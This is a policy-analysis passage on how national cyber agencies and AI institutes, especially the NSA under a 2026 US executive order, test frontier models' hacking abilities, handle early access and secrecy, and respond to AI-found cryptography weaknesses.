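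ANSSI's published work looks more like the NCSC's than UK AISI's. Its page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* treats attackers' use of AI separately from protecting AI systems and using AI for defence. The agency expects AI to help attackers automate their work and tailor it to each victim. In February 2025, for the Paris summit, it led a joint analysis of the cyber risks connected with AI, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA*. Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed, and the BSI and Canada's Cyber Centre were among the foreign agencies that signed the English version.

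*L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), by ANSSI's incident-response team, CERT-FR, is a 12-page summary of the threat in 2025. It covers attackers' use of commercial AI services, how use varies by kind of attacker, the misuse of existing models, and attacks on AI systems. ANSSI returned to attackers' use of AI in *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), its general survey of the year.

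An agency that responds to attacks was well placed to write these threat assessments. They are weak evidence about testing after January 2025, because INESIA would presumably publish any results under its own name. The nearly fifteen months between the Bletchley summit and INESIA's launch are more informative. ANSSI had the hacking expertise throughout that time but is not known to have published an evaluation of a model.

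### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

Australia, Canada and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Britain and the United States. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber agencies publicly warned business leaders about AI, together with the heads of the British NCSC, CISA and the NSA's cyber security directorate. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) they wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they put the timeline at months rather than years.

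They asked leaders to treat cyber security as a core business risk, give their security chiefs authority and money, and make sure defences would work in a real incident. They advised organisations to disconnect systems that need not be exposed, install fixes faster, deal with old unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for a break-in. They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. They acknowledged that none of these actions was new, but said they had become more urgent.

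The agencies cited no test, and *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, noted that they did not name a model either. The omission was surprising because ten days earlier the American government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, which it lifted on 30 June. Company directors had no way to check why the agencies expected such a change within months. When the British NCSC issued its warning in December, it could point to a published test result that included the test's costs and limitations.

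The Five Eyes agencies may well have relied on tests without mentioning them, since UK AISI had published its results for Mythos two months earlier and British and American officials signed the statement. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what the Australian, Canadian or New Zealand agency could have worked out alone. Canada's Cyber Centre had at least listed AI among the trends making attacks worse in its national threat assessment of October 2024, two weeks before the Canadian government announced its institute.

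New Zealand's agency relied on Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, as agencies in other small countries may have to. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, it said that, according to Anthropic, the model could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. It also stated as fact that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, though that figure came from Anthropic too. The agency reported no test of its own and did not mention UK AISI's, so readers learned nothing about the model's abilities that Anthropic had not already announced. Its advice to review existing defences was sensible whether or not Anthropic's figures were right.

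### Access, borrowed results and secrecy

At face value, the evidence from these five countries suggests that cyber agencies warn about AI-enabled attacks whether or not their country has an institute, but do not publish tests of models unless someone sets up a body to do so. The first claim is better supported, and the BSI's study and Canada's threat assessment are clear examples of such warnings.

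Lack of access is another possible explanation for the absence of tests. The companies with the strongest models are American, and the countries that founded the first institutes, Britain and the United States, were also well placed to get access. The BSI could not test Mythos in April 2026, and a German AI institute might not have got access either. Pralle and colleagues warn that the new institute may have difficulty getting access to models before release, and point to recent reports about UK AISI's own experience. But lack of access cannot explain why no agency published a test of the models already on sale.

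For those models, the British and American results are a likelier explanation. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reports that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 model to the European Union in spring 2026, while EU bodies were still waiting for Mythos. UK AISI had already tested GPT-5.5 and found it similar to Mythos on cyber tasks, so European officials could learn roughly what the model could do without testing it themselves. An agency with a limited budget has little reason to repeat that work. If UK AISI had never existed, the BSI or ANSSI might have felt the need to test the model themselves.

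Some agencies may also have tested models in secret. This is a serious possibility for ASD and for the parent agencies of the Canadian and New Zealand centres, which gather intelligence and seldom discuss their methods. New Zealand's NCSC wrote that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which prepares the industry for such models, involves cyber security agencies, but did not name them. Secret testing is less likely at the BSI and ANSSI, which do not hack other countries and so have less to hide. Plattner also said openly that the BSI had not tested Mythos.

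ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, is outside this group but has recently started testing. On 10 September 2026 an EU spokesman said that it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. So a cyber agency was willing to do hands-on work once the companies granted access. But approved partners had had Mythos 5 since June, so ENISA was not testing it before release. The spokesman, in a brief announcement, also did not say whether ENISA was measuring how well the model attacks or how much it could help defenders.

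## The 2026 executive order that put the NSA in charge of a classified test

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. His administration had already removed "safety" from the American institute's name, and his order contains no warning about catastrophe or loss of control. The order is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether a government would have its cyber agencies test AI models for ordinary security reasons, though an imperfect one because the institutes had existed for two and a half years by then.

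### How Washington responded to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the company shared it with 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the software flaws the model found before criminals and foreign states learned of them.

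Cyber agencies got access to Mythos at different times. UK AISI published its evaluation that month, while Germany's BSI had only heard about the model from its developer. CISA was running Mythos on federal code by July. By August the NSA was using it experimentally, even though the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

The Commerce Department acted first. In early May it announced that CAISI, its civilian institute, had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute test unreleased models since 2024, so five leading developers now had agreements with it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that week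 that voluntary testing could give the government what it wanted without coercive powers.

### What section 3 provides

The testing programme is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework for developers.

The agencies had to use the benchmark to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting others in the Department of War, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. NIST's director had to be consulted on the programme's design, but is not among the officials the order lists for these decisions. The order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

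Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. It can then give the government early access, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. These are mainly meant to be organisations that can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company would still be taking part if it allowed only four days, which is how long UK AISI had to test GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

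The White House added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This conceded little because, as Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA can label a company's model even if the company declines to join the programme, because the agency decides by a secret test that nobody can contest. He was right about the order's text, though the NSA would need the company's help to test a model before release. If the company refused, the agency could buy access after the launch and label the model then. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, so its effect would depend on what else the government did.

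### The postponed draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May, but rejected it hours before the ceremony. Under that version, the government would have asked companies for access to new models up to 90 days before release. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition, later said that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying new models, according to Breaking Defense.

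*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed order otherwise nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The reported disagreement was about delay, and the classified test stayed in the order. So even the officials most worried about burdening the industry apparently accepted that the government should measure how well AI models hack.

Testers probably lost less than the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests. Models change quickly before release, so a test three months earlier might measure a noticeably weaker version. Within weeks of UK AISI's first Mythos test, Anthropic supplied a newer version that finished The Last Ones twice as often. Thirty days is also long by the institutes' standards. GPT-6 Astra typically finished Zero Energy in less than two days, so testers could repeat a test of that length many times.

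### Restrictions before there was a test

The government began restricting models before the agencies had finished the test. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version available to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, they cut off all public access until the government lifted them on 30 June.

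On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a wider launch.

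Officials made these decisions before the new benchmark was due. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan may not have known what CAISI or the NSA had found in private, but the government had published no standard by which he or the companies could judge the decisions.

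### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, the day of the official briefing, Semafor reported that the same companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the draft left out details of the final version.

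At the briefing, officials told companies that the framework would stay private. The companies agreed, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants who would see the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), so the White House chose to keep the framework private.

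According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If that means the best models at the time, coverage depends on what competitors have released. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have qualified in April 2026 but might not a year later, when better models were on sale, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but as models improved, it would eventually cover most new ones, and the NSA would have far more to test.

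The exclusion of open-weight models leaves a larger gap. It matters more for American companies that publish their models' weights, because Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, would probably not have joined an American intelligence agency's voluntary programme anyway. A practical argument for the exclusion is that the framework lets the government help choose who gets a model first, and nobody can control who uses a model once its weights are public. But that lack of control is also a good reason to test the model before publication. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attackers were relying partly on cheap open models, none of which would have gone through the American programme.

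Smaller developers complained that they could not find out what the programme required, and Semafor reported fears in the industry that some would stay out for that reason. In September federal agencies were sued over the undisclosed framework, which the group Protect Democracy had criticised (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

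### Whether the NSA has tested anything

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. DiMolfetta cautioned that "access" could mean several things, such as using a finished model through a company's service or running a copy on government machines. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model or whether the voluntary programme had started.

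The best evidence that the NSA examines unreleased models came in early December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency scrutinises them more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or say whether the NSA had tested them under the order. He also gave no sources for these claims, so it is unclear whether "rejected" means a failed test or an official's request for a delay.

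No government has publicly named a model that the NSA has tested under the order or designated as covered. UK AISI, by contrast, published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra within three weeks of testing it. In October, Conner asked whether the American framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra to the British government in November, so the framework evidently did not prevent all such sharing.

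At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced another voluntary scheme, an accord under which the companies would police themselves. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden role had almost certainly influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies.

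### What was left for CAISI

The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements, but a week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

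The pause continued after the agencies finished the framework in August, which had been the stated reason for it. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. In at least one exception, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July. This suggests officials mainly wanted to keep results about American models private, though they may have allowed this publication because the British were involved.

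CAISI is also small and unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

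The table compares the two routes by which the American government can get an unreleased model.

| | CAISI's agreements | The programme under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian institute at NIST | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| When it began | 2024 for Anthropic and OpenAI; May 2026 for three more companies | Framework finished in August 2026; no confirmed start |
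| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber capabilities |
| Open-weight models | CAISI can download and test them without an agreement | Excluded |
| Results | Some published, very few since June 2026 | Classified; shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so the institute published its results because it chose to, or because officials allowed it. Developers still deal with the institute on sensitive matters. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption.

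### Two inferences from the order

It is reasonable to infer that American security officials would have started testing AI models once the models were plainly good at hacking, even if no one had warned them about catastrophe. Trump, who had rescinded Biden's order on AI safety, ordered tests of models' hacking ability within two months of the Mythos announcement. His order was about protecting networks and staying ahead of rivals. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The AI Now Institute's complaint that the leaked framework does not address many of the core concerns about AI safety also suggests such a shift.

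This reasoning would largely hold without the institutes. Anthropic would still have tested its own model, and the 150 organisations that received it could have confirmed that it found real flaws. But the alarm depended on Anthropic's decision to hold the model back and explain why. If Anthropic had released it without comment, officials might have learned how capable it was only from attacks, and probably later.

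The order is weaker evidence of what the NSA would have done on its own, because the White House assigned it the test. The White House had also ordered the agency to run an earlier set of classified tests in an October 2024 directive. DiMolfetta reported that officials had debated the NSA's role in AI for months, but it is not clear whether the agency asked to run the new test.

The other inference is that the institutes' work gave the NSA a head start. By June 2026 CAISI had carried out dozens of evaluations and had agreements with five developers, and the NSA belonged to its TRAINS taskforce. UK AISI had published methods that anyone could copy. Semafor reported that the new framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. The short deadline also suggests that the NSA drew on existing work. The American agencies had 60 days to develop a whole benchmarking process and choose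 a threshold, while UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a single practice network.

They may instead have borrowed from the tests that the White House ordered in October 2024, if the NSA ever built them. Outsiders cannot tell which tests the NSA used, because the benchmark is secret. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models. CAISI's record of evaluations casts doubt on that claim, but its small budget makes it just as doubtful that the institute could have run a large classified programme by itself.

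The institutes' help in getting access to models may have mattered less by 2026. Their agreements had accustomed companies to handing over unreleased models, which would have helped an agency that had no such arrangements. But in June the government showed that it could also get cooperation through pressure. It used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its own launch at the government's request. An administration willing to use export controls this way could probably have obtained early access for the NSA even if no institute had ever negotiated it. That would have been harder in 2023, when no model was dangerous enough to justify such controls.

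The order is better evidence about openness. The American government published evaluations of leading models while the institute led the work, and almost entirely stopped publishing them after it gave the NSA a central role. The White House made that choice, and a different president might let the NSA publish more. Still, officials treated secrecy as natural for an intelligence agency testing models, and extended it to a civilian institute that had worked largely in the open.

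### Critics and defenders of the order

Critics on the left and right have argued that the programme is voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system for frontier models, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration's approach seemed likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

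The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached much the same conclusion. It worried most about favouritism, since a president could secretly approve one company's model and block a competitor's, or give one political party early access as a "trusted partner". It did not claim that either had happened. The centre accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wanted Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

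These critics have a stronger case about the events of June than about section 3 itself. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with export controls, which it could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. But a company deciding whether to join a voluntary programme has to consider everything the government might do if it refuses.

The main argument for the administration's order is that it protects the country without slowing the industry down. Companies choose whether to take part, the access period is short, and the government helps hospitals and utilities get strong defensive tools early. Defenders of the secrecy could add that publishing the threshold would show foreign hackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and that a published benchmark might end up in models' training data. These are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, but they don't explain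 why the White House also withheld the procedures for joining the programme and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less about the NSA's institutional interests, because the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

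Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much of its research as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI went further and proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's "premier institution" for evaluating frontier models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in who tests its models, and its plan would also stop the states from making their own rules. But it had worked with CAISI since 2024, and by then it had good reason to expect that the government would test its models anyway.

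## The NSA as judge and user of the same models

The NSA uses some of the models it judges, and unlike a civilian institute, it can apply what it learns to military defence, spying and codebreaking. In the summer of 2026, while the government was preparing the classified test, NSA staff were trying out Anthropic's Mythos on American military defences and assessing what the model could find in foreign rivals' networks. Over the same months, AI companies were telling the agency about their progress on mathematics that could weaken the encryption protecting the internet, which would interest its codebreakers.

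### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA was reportedly one of the first 40 organisations to get Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency first used the model on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's. By June it was exploring offensive uses, and Anthropic's engineers were showing officials how to use the model and build custom applications. It was unclear whether anyone had used it in a live operation. The NSA kept using the model even though the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

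In August DiMolfetta, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The report does not show that the NSA used Mythos to break into any of the foreign networks, since the agency may have given the model information gathered by other means. Either way, the NSA was measuring much the same ability as UK AISI does, but on real targets that the institute can only imitate.

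The White House had given the NSA both jobs in June. It made the agency a judge of models in the executive order, and in a separate directive it told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The two jobs create conflicting incentives. A low threshold would bring more models into the early-access programme, which might let the NSA's own staff use them sooner. But an agency that relies on a company's models also has a reason not to antagonise the company.

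That June, the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, according to a post by The Economist that Defense One (2026) relayed. DiMolfetta linked the loss to that month's export controls on Anthropic's models. The institutes also depend on companies for access, but they lose only a test when a company withdraws a model, while the NSA could lose a tool that its operations have come to rely on.

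### The September reorganisation

In September General Rudd told NSA staff that the agency would be reorganised within 30 days. Five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, would replace the existing directorates. Matishak, citing anonymous sources, reported that the aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster and that the centers were due to be fully working by January 2027.

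The plan would formally separate the agency's hackers from its AI specialists. Tailored Access Operations, the elite hacking group, was expected to join global intelligence, while AI would have its own center and chief. It was still unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the NSA's AI Security Center. In 2024 the Collaboration Center's head had assured companies that its work with them played no part in offensive operations. If the NSA moves that work into a new center that serves both hackers and defenders, a company with an unreleased model will find it harder to rely on that assurance.

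The NSA's last restructuring on this scale, about a decade ago, was meant to merge its offensive and defensive organisations. Matishak reported that current and former officials still consider it a failure, mainly because it made the bureaucracy more confusing.

Paul Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center when he led the NSA, called the new overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. He also said that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Nakasone now sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies the agency judges.

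### Who knew about the encryption weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI made the December discoveries in their own tests of unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

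The public heard none of this for months. According to VandeHei, the companies spoke privately with the administration, including the NSA and CAISI, in the summer. The administration then asked for a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had put its AI-powered cryptography research on hold in October, Google had nearly stopped its own in November, and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less certain that all the companies had complied. He wrote that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

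On 30 November Anthropic published a separate result, a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards meant to replace today's. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables for adopting the new standards, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

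Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not expect "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. But on the same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It also told them to remove several older encryption methods, without saying whether any had been weakened.

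Officials did not name the companies or explain what they had found, and it was unclear whether the warning concerned Anthropic's papers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin plunged. Some confusion was probably unavoidable, because a more precise warning might have helped attackers. But the agencies could have said that the warning did not concern Anthropic's papers without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

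The British cleared this up the next day, 3 December, when the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use today, and was separate from Anthropic's published work. He would not name the algorithms. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The NCSC had already advised organisations to act urgently in line with its own timetable. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC did not change its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

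Despite its ties to GCHQ, the NCSC told the public more than the NSA had. Those ties still limited what it could say, because the information belonged to the Americans.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the statement of 5 December confirmed what the Financial Times had reported two days earlier about who had found the weaknesses. The companies still withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early. They did not mention a pause, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to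 national security.

A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. It was unclear whether the government meant to make the rules binding, or which agency would enforce them.

### The case against a tester that hacks

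Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, gave Reuters the general objection: with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

If Mythos finds a flaw in Microsoft's software, for example, the NSA can tell Microsoft, which protects American users but also any Iranian ministry that runs the same software. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it against the ministry, which leaves American users exposed until somebody else reports it. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals by using a leaked hacking tool that is widely attributed to the NSA. An institute that found such a flaw would gain nothing by keeping it from Microsoft.

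Test results raise a similar problem. If the NSA published how Mythos performed against a particular kind of foreign network, the owners of such networks would learn what to fix. UK AISI can publish its results for The Last Ones in detail because the company in that test is fictional.

In its warning about encryption, the NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and could benefit in the same way, so it had a reason to let foreign governments replace old encryption slowly. It issued the warning publicly anyway, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. That counts against the view that the NSA always puts spying first. The proposed first look is more worrying, because the agency would learn of a weakness before the people who rely on the affected systems, and the reported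 proposals set no deadline for telling them.

An offensive agency may also test the wrong things for the public's purposes. Skilled operators with custom applications and help from Anthropic's engineers will find out how much Mythos adds to the work of a first-rate team. That is useful for judging the threat from foreign states with similar resources. A hospital has more need to know what a mediocre criminal could do with a cheaper model, and whether this year's models are much better than last year's. The NSA could measure those things too, but its operations give it less reason to.

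The test under the June order covers only hacking, not biological weapons or models that deceive their operators. The White House chose that scope, so it is weak evidence of the NSA's own preferences. The NSA showed some interest in risks beyond ordinary hacking in the joint guidance on AI agents that it signed in October. The narrow scope would matter more if the government treated the NSA's verdict as a general judgement on a model's safety.

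Civilian bodies can also share findings with foreign counterparts more freely, as UK AISI and CAISI did over Kimi K3. The NSA shares information with allies, as it did with the NCSC, but mostly with people who hold clearances. The proposed rules could restrict sharing further. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

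Soghoian expected the restrictions to fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source told Reuters that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The companies and their staff want to resume work, but the point is valid regardless of their motives. The NSA's concern about theft is also reasonable, and a pause could be worthwhile if it gave defenders time to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone else found the weaknesses.

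### What defenders of the NSA can answer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more sympathetic than Soghoian. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue", and that the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw the results. OpenAI had an interest in good relations with the government, but Altman was also accepting limits on his own company's research. He called encryption a special case, so his remarks give less support to NSA control over other kinds of cyber testing.

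Government control does not have to mean NSA control either. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, asked whether the rules should be enforced by a spy agency that the industry does not deeply trust or by a more traditional regulator. The Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American technology and cryptography. Its involvement would not guarantee success, since the government tried and failed to restrict many advanced encryption programs in the 1990s.

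A better argument for the NSA is that only people with clearances and legal authority can test models against real adversaries' networks. Those networks have live defenders, so the NSA could find out whether a model can stay hidden from them, which the institutes' published tests have not shown. But real targets are a poor basis for comparing models, because a network may change between tests, and its owners may notice the first attempt and strengthen their defences. This is a good argument for including the NSA in testing, but not for putting it in charge.

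The United States also has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, representatives of several departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, weigh a flaw's value for intelligence and other operations against the risk to everyone who uses the software. The NSA is therefore not supposed to decide alone whether to keep a flaw it finds with Mythos. The procedure is a safeguard, but outsiders can't easily check it, because most of the deliberations are secret and the NSA runs the secretariat. Confidentiality agreements with companies can also limit what the government discloses. Because the procedure deals with individual flaws, it does not require anyone to reveal that a model has become dangerously good at finding them.

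The NSA's defenders can add that civilian institutes keep secrets too. UK AISI does not publish many of its test tasks, and CAISI said as little as the NSA about the companies' progress on encryption, though the White House had by then restricted what CAISI could publish. Secrecy is also not always a sign of a conflict of interest. Anthropic's attack on the newer standards had no practical effect on systems in use, and the company published it. It withheld the details of the weaknesses that affect current encryption, as a responsible civilian body would probably have done.

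But a tester can protect its methods and still report the result, as UK AISI does. The NSA could announce that a model had passed its threshold without revealing the test or the targets.
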